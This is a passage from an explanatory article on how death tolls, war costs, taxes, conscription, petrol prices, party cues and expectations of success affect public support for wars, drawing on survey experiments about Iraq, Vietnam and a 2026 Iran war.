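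In the first of those experiments, respondents read a short fact sheet before the article. It described Ukraine as either similar to the United States in its politics and society or different from it. Those who read that it was similar were 0.40 points more supportive on the seven-point scale than those who read that it was different. News of the six-figure casualty toll raised support by less, 0.24 points.

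The same team also surveyed 2,020 Americans in six waves and asked which aspect of the war they heard about most often in the news. The share who named civilian casualties fell from about 29% in the first wave to 18% in the last. People who named them were more likely to approve of American help for Ukraine in the next wave, but people who sympathise with Ukraine may notice such news more. If attention fades while the toll keeps rising, people should have more to learn from a later correction, though perhaps less interest in learning it.

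### How big a correction is

Experiments with invented wars generally find that support falls as deaths rise, but experiments with real figures find weaker and less consistent effects. The most obvious explanation, that many people already know the real figure, is only partly true for Iraq. Pew's respondents only had to pick a broad range, whereas the students in Boettcher and Cobb's February 2005 experiment had to name a number, and only 15% came within 20% of the true toll of 1,464.

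Even so, most people's guesses could be inexact and still need only a small correction. The students' median guess was 1,000. In Mueller's account, support depends on the factor by which the toll has grown, so the table gives each gap in tenfold steps.

| Comparison | Lower figure | Higher figure | Tenfold steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths in Johns and Davies' Iran scenario | 50 | 50,000 | 3.00 |
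| Iraqi civilian deaths, 2007: median guess and a low estimate of the toll | 9,890 | 54,000 | 0.74 |
| American deaths in Iraq, February 2005: students' median guess and the toll | 1,000 | 1,464 | 0.17 |
| American deaths in Iraq, February 2007: median guess and the toll | 2,974 | about 3,100 | 0.02 |

In Bahador and Walker's curve for Iraq, support for the war falls 17.2 points with each tenfold rise in deaths. If deaths caused the whole decline, a student who learned in 2005 that the toll was 1,464 and not 1,000 would become about 3 points less likely to support the war. An experiment with 1,000 people in two equal groups has a margin of error of about 6 points. Researchers would need around 4,400 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 3-point effect. A correction experiment of ordinary size could easily miss the effect even if the cost-benefit account were right.

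People's estimates of the Iraqi civilian toll were much further off, but people give these deaths less weight. At the rate Johns and Davies found among Americans, correcting the whole error would lower support by about 0.09 points on their 0–6 scale. Gelpi also expected little change. According to Nyhan's *Misperceptions of civilian casualties in Iraq*, he thought that people in democracies generally accept inflicting civilian casualties, and that they might be even more tolerant in Iraq because other Iraqis caused many of the deaths. Boettcher and Cobb's experiments dealt with American and enemy dead, so they don't test how people respond to civilian deaths.

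### What people compare the number with

Few people can say whether 1,464 deaths is a lot for a war. Boettcher and Cobb give the example of a battle that kills five Americans. Five deaths is high compared with the daily average in Iraq, which was about two when they wrote, but low compared with the total of 2,538. A spokesman who also reports the number of enemy dead gives the public a third comparison, which makes the battle look better.

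In the experiment, telling students how many of the enemy had died changed how they saw the battle, but it made little difference whether 5 Americans had died or 25. With only about 60 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Even so, a fivefold difference is much larger than most corrections of the American toll.

People may also compare a toll with their own limit. Boettcher and Cobb asked the students how many American deaths would be acceptable in an unnamed military intervention, and how many they thought there had been in Iraq. Students' opinions of the war did not seem to be related to their guesses about Iraq, but were related to whether those guesses were above or below their own limits, as these figures for Bush voters show.

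| Bush voters | Guess below own limit | Guess above own limit |
|---|---|---|
| American casualties so far are acceptable | 79% | 6% |
| Keep the troops in Iraq | 92% | 73% |

Students who had already turned against the war may have named a low limit for that reason, so the limit may not explain their opposition. Among students who hadn't voted for Bush, about half wanted to withdraw, both in the group whose limit had been exceeded and in the group whose limit had not.

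If people do think in terms of limits, many corrections will not change their support for a war. The median limit was 500 deaths, and the most common answer was zero. A student with a limit of 500 who believed that 1,000 soldiers had died was already past it, and learning that the toll was 1,464 would not have changed that. Only students whose limit lay between their guess and the true toll would have crossed it. Teresa Myers and Andrew Hayes, who also studied local deaths in Iraq, likewise shifted their focus from the official count to people's perceptions of it in a 2010 paper, *Reframing the Casualties Hypothesis*.

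### Corrections in opposite directions

An average can hide changes that cancel out. *Too Pacifist in Peace, Too Bellicose in War* describes a school of thought in which individual errors offset one another, so public opinion as a whole would look much the same if people were better informed. The article tests a "darker possibility", that a lack of information directly affects opinions.

Whether errors offset one another depends on the war and the year. In April 2004, far more Americans underestimated their country's losses in Iraq than overestimated them, so the effects of correcting them could have cancelled out only in part, which makes cancelling a poor explanation for Berinsky's result. In late 2009, Pew Research Center found that overestimates were common for Afghanistan. If the cost-benefit account is right, publishing the true toll at that time should have raised support for the war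 there.

Corrections can also move support in opposite directions because people use the same fact differently, as Boettcher and Cobb's two groups of voters did. *Survey Experiments and the External Validity of Treatments* concludes that the effects of a typical survey experiment are likely to appear only in particular subgroups of the public. Researchers may miss these effects if they look only at the national average, but if they test enough subgroups, they will find some apparent effects by chance.

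### Settled opinions

By 2004 most Americans already had an opinion about Iraq, which probably explains part of the difference between the results for real and invented wars. It can't explain all of it, because opinions about real wars sometimes change, as they did in the experiments on Afghanistan and Ukraine.

Experiments on welfare spending suggest that the way people are corrected matters too. In *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship*, Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues (2000) distinguish people who lack information from misinformed people, who confidently hold wrong beliefs. In their first experiment, giving some respondents a set of facts about welfare did not change their opinions, and the people who knew least were the most confident. In a later experiment, students estimated the share of the national budget spent on welfare and said what it should be. Some were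 then immediately told the true share, and this blunter correction changed their opinions.

In the second design, the students set their own standard just before they saw the fact, so they could compare the two. A version about war would ask people how many deaths they thought there had been and how many they could accept, and then tell them the actual number. Boettcher and Cobb collected both numbers, but their articles gave the losses from one battle, not the total. Berinsky's respondents learned the total but had to decide for themselves what to compare it with.

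Outside experiments, people seldom receive such direct corrections. They are more likely to hear a figure along with someone's interpretation of it. Americans often correct false beliefs about foreign policy when they receive the facts, and they change their policy views when trusted elites support the new information, according to earlier research cited in a Peace Science Digest account of an experiment on the risks of terrorism.

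### Measuring beliefs as well as support

A researcher who measures only support can't tell these explanations apart. Li and Gulotty, in *Information Exposure and Belief Manipulation in Survey Experiments*, note that researchers often assume, without checking, that respondents took in the information and changed their beliefs. Of 67 recent articles in leading political science journals, only nine reported checking whether respondents had taken in the key fact. Where researchers did check, the share of respondents who passed ranged from 29% to 93%. If 30% of people skip over a death toll, the measured effect will be about 30% too small.

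Li and Gulotty recommend asking what people believe both before and after they receive the information. Researchers can then estimate the effect of the belief itself:

**effect of belief = difference in support between the groups ÷ difference in belief between the groups**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who read the toll then believe 1,400 soldiers have died, while people who did not read it believe 1,000 have. Support for the war is 49% in the first group and 50% in the second. That is a drop of one point for 400 additional believed deaths, or 2.5 points per 1,000. The one-point difference looks negligible only because reading the toll raised people's estimates by just 400 deaths.

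The method has two conditions that are hard to meet in wartime. First, the information must affect support only by changing people's beliefs. A death toll also reminds people of the dead, which could lower support even among those who already knew the number. Asking everyone to guess the toll first reduces this problem, because guessing reminds the comparison group of the dead too. Second, the information must not move anyone's belief in the wrong direction. The division also fails when high and low guesses cancel out, because the average belief then hardly changes. Researchers therefore have to analyse people who guessed too low separately from those who guessed too high.

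Li and Gulotty gave people in Taiwan the real figures on how much the island's exports depended on mainland China. People who had underestimated the dependence and then revised their belief upwards gave more weight to economic development and less to democratic elections. Li and Gulotty had expected a backlash, in which people who learned of greater dependence would support democracy more strongly.

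## Money: taxes, debt and prices

In most of these studies, participants learned how many people had died. A war also costs money. People may hear the total on the news, pay part of it in tax, or pay more for petrol because the fighting has disrupted the oil trade. Someone unmoved by a total of $48 billion may still resent a new tax or higher fuel prices.

### The bill for the Iran war

The Pentagon first publicly estimated the Iran war's cost at $25 billion in late April 2026, then raised the estimate to $29 billion two weeks later. Much of the increase came from better estimates of the cost of repairing and replacing equipment (Rosenberg, *Pentagon Estimate for Iran War Cost Rises to $29 Billion*, 2026). The estimate was $43.6 billion in September (Roll Call, *Pentagon’s latest Iran war cost estimate*, 2026) and had reached $48.3 billion by November (Israel National News, *Iran war costs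 US $48.3 billion*, 2026). The November figure still left out damage to American bases. In May, the Pentagon's acting comptroller had told senators that nobody yet knew how the bases would be rebuilt or how much allies would pay.

Broader estimates include more of these costs. When the Pentagon's figure was $25 billion, officials familiar with internal assessments put the true cost closer to $50 billion, according to CBS News' *Iran war's true cost closer to $50 billion, not $25 billion*. *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives about $40 billion (range $34 billion to $42 billion), including damage to bases and the military's higher fuel bills. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress, estimated $38 billion up to August 1, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran war costs surge to $45.1 billion, Pentagon tells Congress*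 (2026). Stephen Semler of the Center for International Policy estimated much more, $71.8 billion for 60 days of war, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

People can also overestimate a war's cost by misreading a real figure. In the summer the Trump administration asked Congress for $67.1 billion in extra defence funding. According to CSIS's *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request* (2026), the White House budget director had put the war's cost at about $30 billion, so more than half of the defence request was apparently for other things.

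The Pentagon's first estimate comes to roughly $75 for each of about 340 million Americans, its November estimate to $140 and Semler's to $210. None of these includes what households paid in higher prices.

### Totals and public opinion

Few people are likely to know a war's total cost. In Gallup's 1941 poll, only 5% gave a figure close to the financial cost of the First World War. But a president might still lose political support for spending a lot on a war.

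*Wars, presidents and popularity* (Geys, 2009) compared war spending with presidential approval in the United States from 1948 to 2008. Presidents generally became less popular as they spent more on war. During the Korean War, spending itself was associated with lower approval. Including spending also changed the estimated effect of casualties for Korea and for Iraq and Afghanistan, so studies that count only the dead may misjudge how much the deaths affected approval.

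The data can't show that people reacted to total spending. Spending tends to rise in the same months as casualties and setbacks, and a president's approval depends on much more than a war. Geys argues that the public observes and understands the financial cost, which is hard to reconcile with Gallup's result. People may instead have felt the spending through taxes and prices.

The link between spending and approval was weaker when unemployment was high. Geys, in *Blood, taxes, and public opinion*, suggests that people then see war spending as an economic stimulus. If so, spending that counts against a war in a strong economy could count partly in its favour in a weak one.

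Gleditsch, Tago and Tanaka (2019), in *Spurred by Threats or Afraid of War?*, tested economic information in an experiment with 1,461 Japanese adults. Some first read that China and Japan were each other's top trading partners and that trade had grown. Others first read that the two countries were potential military threats to each other and that both had increased military spending. The researchers hoped each message would make people think about what a conflict might cost. Respondents then read that Japan had decided to station destroyers at islands that China also claims.

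Respondents then rated their approval from 1 to 5. The average was about 4.1 after the trade message and 4.0 after the military one, a difference significant only at the looser 10% level. Adding a graph lowered approval a little more. The experiment had no comparison group that read neither message, although the researchers' earlier experiment found that information about trade reduced support for military action. The researchers gave nobody an estimate of what a conflict would cost, and their graph of military spending did not use the real figures. The experiment suggests that reminders of possible costs have a small effect, but it doesn't test the effect of accurate information about them.

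### Paying by tax or by borrowing

There is better experimental evidence that people respond to having to pay part of the cost themselves. In *Borrowing Support for War*, Flores-Macías and Kreps (2017) asked Americans and Britons about hypothetical wars. Some read that the government would pay from its existing budget and by borrowing, as both countries have done recently. Others read that it would introduce a war tax.

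The figures below come from *When people have to pay a discrete tax to fund it*, a Daily Kos blog post about the paper. According to the post, the samples were 2,500 Americans and 2,122 Britons.

| Respondents and type of war | Fall in support with a war tax |
|---|---|
| Britons, average | 12 points |
| Americans, average | 10 points |
| Americans, war in the national interest | 8 points |
| Americans, war with mixed aims | 9 points |
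| Americans, war to promote values | 12 points |

The tax reduced support from 51.7% to 43.6% even when the war was to defend a key ally. Flores-Macías and Kreps found that the effect held across party lines.

Other accounts of the research give larger numbers. In the Niskanen Center podcast *How Debt Finance Leads to War and Defense Spending* (2018), Sarah Kreps says a war tax lowers support by about 16 percent, and gives the example of a fall from 50% to 35%. Peace Science Digest's *War Finance Methods and Public Support for War* gives an average drop of 11% and a maximum of 16%. Some of the disagreement may come from mixing percentages with percentage points. The fall from 51.7% to 43.6% is 8 points, or 16% of the original support.

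The experiment varied who would pay for the war and when, but did not test whether people would support a war less if they learned it cost more than they thought. Someone in the borrowing group could know the war would be expensive and still expect the cost to fall on other people, or on nobody in particular.

Some of the effect may also come from dislike of taxes in general. When Kreps and Flores-Macías asked Americans why they opposed a war tax, people asked what would come next, "a walking tax, an air tax, a breathing tax". Those people might object just as much to a new tax for roads. A broad tax that falls on ordinary households lowers support for military action, but a tax aimed at the wealthy does not seem to.

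In a follow-up experiment with Americans, a war tax lowered support by 12 points and casualties lowered it by 20. This is a reason to take financial costs seriously, but it doesn't show that deaths always matter more. A large enough tax could presumably lower support more than a small number of deaths.

Americans have had little chance to react to a war tax. Kreps says the last one was under Lyndon Johnson, who delayed it during the Vietnam War partly because he feared people would turn against the war and look more critically at his social programmes. Presidents since then have borrowed to fund wars, which lets them keep more support than they would if voters had to pay immediately.

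### Conscription

A draft also makes people bear a war's costs themselves. In theory it could lower support by putting more people at risk, or raise it by signalling that the war is important. In a survey experiment, Horowitz and Levendusky (2011), in *Drafting Support for War*, found that a draft lowered Americans' support, and the result held in several settings. They attribute the effect to self-interest.

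Two experiments by Douglas Kriner and Francis Shen, described in Peace Science Digest's *Military Draft, Inequality, and War Support*, suggest that fairness also matters. Respondents in 2011 considered defending South Korea from an invasion, and those in 2014 considered overthrowing a government that had apparently sponsored a terrorist attack. Some read that the war would require a draft, and some of those also read that the draft would spread the sacrifice more equally across society.

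In 2011, the draft significantly reduced support among Democrats but not among Republicans. In 2014, it reduced support in both parties. When people read that the draft would make sacrifice more equal, support recovered among Democrats but did not change significantly among Republicans. Self-interest doesn't easily explain the recovery among Democrats, because a fairer draft wouldn't make most people safer.

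The best evidence from a real war comes from the Vietnam draft lottery of 1969, which gave young men numbers at random. Those with low numbers were more likely to have to serve. According to Washington Monthly, Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker found that these men still had less favourable opinions of the war when interviewed in 1982 and 1997, and had moved permanently towards the Democratic Party.

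Men with high and low lottery numbers could read the same news about the war, but they faced different risks of having to fight in it. The lottery therefore shows that a personal cost can change opinion without any difference in information about the war's total cost. It also shows that the change can last for decades, whereas the effect of a local soldier's death on survey answers seems to fade within weeks.

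Lower public support doesn't necessarily prevent wars. Margulies notes in *Drafting restraint* that there is little evidence that countries with conscription start fewer wars.

### Petrol as the leading worry

The Iran war brought no draft and, for most people, no visible tax, but drivers soon paid more for petrol. Pew Research Center's *Gas Prices Are Americans’ Top Concern in Iran War* (2026), a survey of 3,507 adults, found that 69% of Americans were concerned in late March about higher fuel prices as a result of the war. This was the most common worry Pew asked about, ahead of ground troops, large numbers of military casualties, terrorist attacks in the United States and a wider war. Fuel prices worried 79% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans.

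Pew asked how concerned people were about each outcome, not which outcomes affected their view of the war, so its results don't mean that petrol prices mattered more than deaths to people's support. At that point 13 Americans had died, so many people were also comparing higher prices they were already paying with heavy casualties that might never happen.

Higher petrol prices cost drivers a lot compared with their share of the government's bill. YouGov calculated that the average price in every state rose by $0.89 to $1.48 a gallon between February 26 and April 10. A driver who buys ten gallons a week would pay about $9 to $15 more a week. If prices stayed that high, the extra cost would reach $140, the average American's share of the Pentagon's November estimate, in ten to sixteen weeks.

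Among Republicans, 56% of those who were extremely or very concerned about fuel prices were confident in Trump's decisions on Iran, compared with 86% of those who weren't concerned. Higher prices may have made the concerned group less confident in him, or Republicans who already doubted Trump may have been more willing to say that the war was making fuel expensive.

### Perceived and actual price rises

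YouGov's analysis supports the second explanation, at least in part. In its April poll with *The Economist*, 75% of people who strongly opposed the war said that petrol prices were going up a lot where they lived, compared with 31% of those who strongly supported it. That gap is weak evidence that expensive petrol turned people against the war, because people in the states with the biggest price rises were hardly more likely to report big rises. In states where prices had risen by $1.30 or more, 57% said that prices were going up a lot, compared with 53% in states where they had risen by less than $0.90.

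Party and support for the war made much more difference, as the table shows.

| Share who say petrol prices are going up a lot | States with rises below $1.18 | States with rises of $1.18 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 67% | 69% |
| Republicans | 44% | 42% |
| Opponents of the war | 69% | 70% |
| Supporters of the war | 35% | 34% |

Even among Republicans, 54% of those outside Trump's MAGA movement said prices were going up a lot, compared with 36% of those in it. People's views of the war may therefore affect the cost they report. YouGov notes that something else, such as opinion of Trump, may instead affect both. Some supporters may also have known that prices had risen steeply but been reluctant to tell a pollster.

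The analysis can't rule out an effect of petrol prices on support for the war. As with national deaths, a comparison between states would miss any effect that was the same everywhere. Prices rose sharply everywhere, so even someone in the least affected state could reasonably say that they had gone up a lot. State averages also hide differences between towns. People's answers were somewhat related to what they paid. Among people who gave the price of their last fill-up, 59% of those who said prices were going up a lot had paid at least $4 a gallon, compared with 42% of those who said prices were going up a little.

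Even so, the petrol price counts against the idea that people only need accurate information. Drivers see it on a sign every few days, so they don't have to trust the Pentagon or a newspaper for it. Supporters and opponents of the war still gave very different accounts of how much it had risen.

### Asking what would change people's minds

Pollsters can avoid these problems by asking people directly whether they would oppose a war if petrol prices rose, but the answers are likely to overstate the effect, because people who already oppose the war can only answer yes. Suppose 60% of people already oppose a war, and 72% say they would oppose it if petrol rose by another dollar. A journalist could report that 72% would turn against the war over petrol, but at most 12% would be changing their minds.

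The 12% is probably too high as well. The question behind it, like Gelpi and colleagues' question about 2,000 civilian deaths, mentions one cost and none of the war's possible benefits, which gives people with no firm view a strong hint about how to answer.

Because the war-tax experiments assign participants at random, the effect they measure doesn't come from people who already opposed the war. But participants hear about the tax just before giving their opinion, and no politician defends it as a patriotic duty, so the 10-point effect among Americans may be larger than the effect of a real tax. It is still better evidence than answers to survey questions about what people would think if there were a war tax.

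People also have to imagine noticing the future cost and blaming the war for it. In February, a supporter of the war might have sincerely said that a rise of a dollar a gallon would be too much. By April, prices had risen by about that much, but most supporters did not say that prices were going up a lot.

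## How party and expected success shape the reading of losses

Supporters and opponents of the Iran war disagreed about how much petrol prices had risen. During the Iraq war, Americans of different parties mostly agreed on the facts but still disagreed about the war. In *Same facts, different interpretations* (2007), Gaines, Kuklinski and colleagues questioned the same people repeatedly as conditions in Iraq changed. They distinguished between what people believed to be true, how they interpreted it, and what they thought of how the war was being handled.

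Most people's factual beliefs were similar and fairly accurate, but their interpretations differed by party in predictable ways. Their opinions followed their interpretations rather than their factual beliefs. Suppose two people know that 1,000 American soldiers have died. One compares this with the 58,000 Americans who died in Vietnam and calls the toll low, while the other compares it with the roughly 150 killed in action in the 1991 Gulf War and calls it terrible. Giving them the correct figure would not settle their disagreement, because neither is wrong about the number.

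People who knew more were better at using interpretations to defend their own side's views. Someone who reads a lot about a war has more comparisons to choose from and more events to cite. Teaching people about a war may therefore give them better arguments for what they already think.

Interpretations are hard to separate from opinions. Someone who calls 1,000 deaths "too many" may just be saying that they oppose the war. The same overlap may explain part of the disagreement about petrol prices, because whether a price is going up "a lot" is partly a matter of judgement.

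### Taking a lead from politicians

Adam Berinsky's theory of elite cues offers one explanation for why people interpret a war's losses along party lines. Even people who know few facts about a war can learn whether their party supports it.

The American public, like its party leaders, united behind the Second World War, in which about 400,000 Americans died, but split over Iraq. In October 2002, nearly all Republicans in Congress voted to authorise war in Iraq, compared with 39% of House Democrats and 58% of Senate Democrats. But the comparison between the wars can't isolate the effect of leaders on public opinion, because Japan had attacked the United States and Iraq had not.

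Berinsky's better evidence compares people within each war. People who follow politics closely know where their leaders stand, so if leaders shape opinion, these people should be furthest apart when the parties disagree and closest together when the parties agree. Berinsky found that over Iraq, the gap between Democrats and Republicans widened as political knowledge increased, while in the Second World War, once the United States was fighting, better-informed people on both sides of politics converged. The cost-benefit account does not easily explain this result, because well-informed Democrats and Republicans had access to the same information about costs.

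The political scientist John Zaller, who developed an influential theory of how elites shape public opinion, counts Berinsky's book *In Time of War* among the most persuasive evidence that they do. But the theory has trouble explaining the months before the invasion of Iraq, when many Democrats opposed the war even though few American politicians spoke out against it. Berinsky argues that Democrats only needed to know where President Bush stood to take the other side. In work discussed by Good Authority, Danny Hayes and Matt Guardino argue that some Democrats and independents were following foreign leaders, whose objections American news outlets had reported widely.

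Good Authority treats this as a detail of the Iraqi case that leaves Berinsky's main claim intact, but it makes the claim harder to test. If people can follow their own leaders, react against the other party's, or take cues from foreign ones, almost any pattern of opinion will match some leader's position.

### When a party is divided

The cost-benefit account and Berinsky's account could each be right under different conditions. *Following the Party in Time of War?* (2018), an experiment published in the journal *International Interactions*, varied the news of American deaths and what politicians said about the war. In some versions, politicians disagreed, but not along party lines.

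People who identified with a party generally did not respond to news of casualties, but they became noticeably more responsive when they saw their own party as divided over the war. Independents responded regardless of what politicians said. The researchers counted people who leaned towards a party as partisans, so the independents were only those with no leaning.

The effect of a casualty report on national support depends on which groups respond to it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a report of heavy losses lowers support by 6 points among independents, who make up a tenth of the public, and does not change it among partisans. National support falls by 0.6 points. If the president's party, which makes up 45% of the public, then splits and the same report also lowers support among its voters by 4 points, national support falls by 2.4 points. The death toll could be equally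 accurate and equally well known in both cases.

In *Political Elites and Public Support for War*, Howell and Kriner (2007) studied politicians' influence on public support for the Iraq war. They compared 5,118 speeches about Iraq made in Congress between March 2003 and May 2006 with 97 polls on the decision to go to war. About two thirds of the speeches were critical of the president. When the share of critical speeches by a party's own members was 5 points higher, support among that party's voters was about 4.5 points lower. Criticism by Republican members had no detectable relationship with the views of Democratic voters.

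The relationship between the death toll and support also differed by party. Converted to the tenfold steps of Mueller's curve, their estimates imply that Democratic support fell by about 22 points for each tenfold rise in American deaths. Republican support fell by between zero and 5 points, depending on how they measured speeches. Bahador and Walker's figure of 17.2 points for the whole country therefore does not show the large difference between the parties.

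Howell and Kriner caution that these results don't show cause, because members of Congress may criticise a war after their voters have turned against it. Voters may also never hear the speeches. To get around both problems, the researchers ran three experiments with 1,617 adults in the spring of 2006.

In the Iraq experiment, everyone read that President Bush saw considerable progress and opposed a fixed timetable for withdrawal. Most also read that another group agreed or disagreed with him, but were given no new facts about the war. The other two experiments used the same design with invented proposals to attack Eritrea for harbouring terrorists and Liberia for human rights abuses. The table shows average support for the president's position on a scale from 1 to 7. Asterisks mark differences from the first row that are significant at the looser 10% level.

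| What people read | Iraq: Democrats | Iraq: Republicans | Eritrea: Democrats | Eritrea: Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The president's position only | 3.32 | 4.65 | 2.63 | 4.06 |
| Many Republicans in Congress disagree | 2.90* | 4.84 | 2.21* | 3.26* |
| Many Democrats in Congress disagree | 3.13 | 5.32* | 2.42 | 4.00 |
| Many Democrats in Congress agree | 3.36 | 5.38* | 2.79 | 4.15 |

Republican opposition to the attack on Eritrea lowered support in both parties. Howell and Kriner expected this because they think a message persuades people when it comes from their own side or goes against the speaker's interests. For Republican voters, a Republican who opposes a Republican president meets both conditions. But such criticism of the Iraq war did not change Republicans' support, perhaps because their views were already settled after three years of war.

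Howell and Kriner also report a backlash, in which Republicans became more supportive of Bush on Iraq after reading that Democrats disagreed with him. The evidence for this is weak, because Republican support rose just as much when Democrats agreed with him. It was also higher in seven of the eight groups that read about someone else's position than in the group that read only the president's. Each group had only 62 to 90 Republicans, so those who read only the president's position may have been unusually lukewarm by chance. In any case, a backlash against a politician would differ from a backlash against a factual correction.

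Criticism from the president's own party may also reach more people. Baum and Groeling (2009) argue in *Journalists’ Incentives and Media Coverage of Elite Foreign Policy Evaluations* that journalists' choices skew which politicians' views the public hears. A dispute inside the governing party is more newsworthy than another attack by the opposition.

The two researchers also tested the effect of such messages on 1,610 students. Each student watched a news video and read a web report in which members of Congress praised or criticised the Bush administration. Among Republicans, disapproval of Bush's handling of national security was nearly 22 points lower after praise from Republicans than after criticism from Republicans. Among Democrats, the difference was 6 points and could have been due to chance. Independents responded to politicians who departed from their party's expected position.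 Their disapproval was about 14 points lower after praise from Democrats than after criticism from Republicans, but it hardly differed between the more predictable messages, Republican praise and Democratic criticism.

Every group of students saw praise or criticism, so the experiment can't show which of the two moved people. It also didn't vary the number of deaths. It supports the idea that Republican critics can influence Republican voters, but only the 2018 experiment tested whether a split makes those voters pay more attention to losses.

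The Iran war may be another example. Republicans outside the MAGA movement turned against it between April and mid-July 2026, a period when Iran was killing no American troops. Disagreement among Republican politicians could have caused the change, but so could petrol prices or disappointment that the war had not ended.

### A ladder of deaths

People's expectations of success are another reason they respond differently to the same losses. Gelpi, Reifler and Feaver (2007), in *Iraq the Vote*, measured casualty tolerance just before the November 2004 presidential election. They told every respondent that the United States had suffered about 1,000 military deaths in Iraq, then asked whether the respondent would support continued military action "until a new Iraqi government can take over" if it caused no additional American deaths.

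People who said yes heard the question again with a limit of 1,500 total deaths, then 5,000, then 50,000, until they said no.

| American deaths in the question | Still support military action | Stop at this question |
|---|---|---|
| No additional deaths | 77% | 23% |
| Up to 1,500 in total | 53% | 24% |
| Up to 5,000 in total | 33% | 20% |
| Up to 50,000 in total | 16% | 17% |

About four people in ten either opposed the operation even if nobody else died or would have accepted 50,000 deaths, so no toll up to that number changed their position. The rest had a limit somewhere in between, so a rising toll could in principle lead them to withdraw their support.

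The answers come surprisingly close to later levels of support. If support falls evenly between the rungs on Mueller's logarithmic scale, about 36% would still back the operation at 4,221 deaths. When the toll reached that number in December 2008, average support in the polls was 35%. Some of this closeness is luck, since the polls asked different questions and people in 2004 could not know how the war would go.

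The ladder has weaknesses as a measure. A series of rising numbers may suggest to people that they ought to stop somewhere. The wording also describes the operation as ending in a handover to an Iraqi government, which makes the deaths seem to serve a purpose. Mentioning the wounded as well as the dead did not change the answers.

Gelpi and colleagues also asked whether people approved of Bush's decision to use force and whether they thought the United States was likely to succeed. The table groups respondents by their answers and shows each group's estimated chance of accepting at least 1,500 deaths and of voting for Bush.

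| View of the war | Share of respondents | Accept at least 1,500 deaths | Vote for Bush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decision, success likely | 49% | 89% | 83% |
| Right decision, success unlikely | 8% | 34% | 53% |
| Wrong decision, success likely | 15% | 40% | 26% |
| Wrong decision, success unlikely | 29% | 21% | 13% |

Gelpi and colleagues conclude that people's tolerance for casualties depends more on whether they expect the war to succeed, while their vote depends more on whether they think invading was right. Someone who thinks the war is hopeless has little reason to accept more deaths, even if they support the original decision, but someone who thinks the war was wrong but winnable may want to finish it.

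The effects of the two beliefs differ less than this conclusion suggests. Expecting success raised tolerance by 55 points among people who thought the war was right, while thinking the war was right raised it by 49 points among people who expected success. The difference is clearer when the team uses all four answers to each question, from "very likely" to "not at all likely" and from "strongly approve" to "strongly disapprove". A one-step increase in expected success then has about twice the effect of a one-step increase in approval of the decision.

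Siroky's *Casualty Sensitivity in Wartime* reached the opposite ranking, using a Harris poll of 1,014 adults taken a week into the invasion. Among people who did not think the campaign was successful, those who thought the war was right had 13 to 20 times the odds of supporting it, depending on the measure of support. (The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no.) Among people who thought the war was wrong, those who saw the campaign as successful had only 1.5 to 2.4 times the odds of supporting it.

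Siroky's measures of support, which help explain the difference, were approval of the action in Iraq, approval of Bush's handling of it, and whether the war was worth the cost. All three are close in meaning to whether the war was right, so a strong relationship is unsurprising. People answering the ladder, by contrast, are asked to set aside their view of the original decision. The poll was also taken before Baghdad fell, when people had little experience of a long occupation to judge.

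In earlier work, Feaver and Gelpi divided Americans into four groups, whose sizes vary with the mission. About 30–35% are hawks who support almost any operation, and 10–30% are doves who oppose almost any. Another 15–20% support an operation only if losses are very low, and 15–40% accept mounting losses as long as they expect success. If this is right, a higher death toll will mainly affect support among the 15–20% who want very few losses. The group that cares about success would respond more to evidence that the war was failing, though some of its members may see a high death toll as a sign of failure.

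### Does expected success cause support?

Berinsky, later with the political scientist James Druckman, objected to both the measurement of perceived success and the assumed direction of cause. People may say a war will succeed because they already support it. Berinsky argued that perceived success is best understood as another measure of support for the war, which party leaders shape. If so, its close relationship with casualty tolerance shows little more than that people answer similar questions in similar ways.

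The measurement problem is serious because "success" has no fixed meaning. Mystery Pollster cites a survey by Westhill Partners and *The Hotline* in which the share confident of success in Iraq ranged from 37% to 64%, depending on how the question defined it. Gelpi's team did not define success. When a question is vague, people have more room to answer with their general feeling about the war, as David Moore of Gallup also argued.

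Gelpi and colleagues reply that expected success and approval of the decision are related but distinct. The correlation between them was 0.66, where 1 would mean that each perfectly predicted the other. Nearly a quarter of respondents gave mixed answers, saying the war was right but would fail, or wrong but would succeed. If both questions measured only general support for the war, mixed answers should be rare, and the people who gave them should not differ so consistently in their votes and their tolerance of losses.

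Gelpi responded to the question of causal direction in the comments on Mystery Pollster's post. One of his two main replies was that his team had analysed Republicans and Democrats separately, as well as people who approved and disapproved of Bush. Expected success had the largest effect on casualty tolerance in all four groups, so he argued that the result could not be just a matter of support for Bush. But Democrats differ in how much they support a war, and those who support it more may be more optimistic for that reason.

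Second, the team had used a statistical model that estimates influence in both directions at once, and found that expected success influenced tolerance of losses, not the reverse. Such a model needs a factor that affects tolerance only by affecting expected success. Berinsky recalled that an early version had used people's general support for the military. That choice is doubtful because someone who admires the military may expect it to win and also be more willing to accept its losses for other reasons. Both men agreed that experiments would be a better test.

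Gelpi and colleagues found that party had only a small relationship with casualty tolerance once they accounted for expected success and approval of the decision to go to war. This result doesn't settle which explanation is right either, because Berinsky would expect it too if people learned from their party whether the war was right and likely to succeed. Their answers to those two questions would then already reflect most of the party's influence.

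Later experiments support part of Gelpi's expected-success argument. In the Esor experiment, a randomly assigned higher chance of success made people more likely to choose a strategy, and support for a war could not have caused that difference. But the argument also implies that each death matters less when success is likely, and the experiments with hypothetical wars gave mixed evidence for this.

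The ladder can't separate these two possibilities. If expected success simply makes people more supportive of a war, more of them will say yes at every rung, even if each additional death matters as much to them as to anyone else.

The dispute had practical consequences because Feaver joined the National Security Council staff in 2005 and helped draft the Bush administration's strategy for Iraq. Bush repeatedly promised victory in the speech that accompanied it. Gelpi denied that the research meant a president could rally the public just by saying "victory". His team left open whether people judge success from events or from what politicians and journalists say about them. They cite the Tet Offensive of 1968, which the American press reported as a disaster for the United States even though it was a tactical failure for the Communist forces that launched it.

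### Rejecting losses, explaining them away or giving them little weight

Partisan resistance means responding less, or not at all, to facts that count against one's own party's position. People may reject the figure, accept it but explain it away, or accept it as bad news but give it little weight. In the formula from the first section, rejection lowers the share who accept the figure, while the other two responses change the weight people give it. Explaining the figure away can even reverse the weight's sign, as when someone supports the war more because they take heavy losses as evidence that the enemy is making a last stand.

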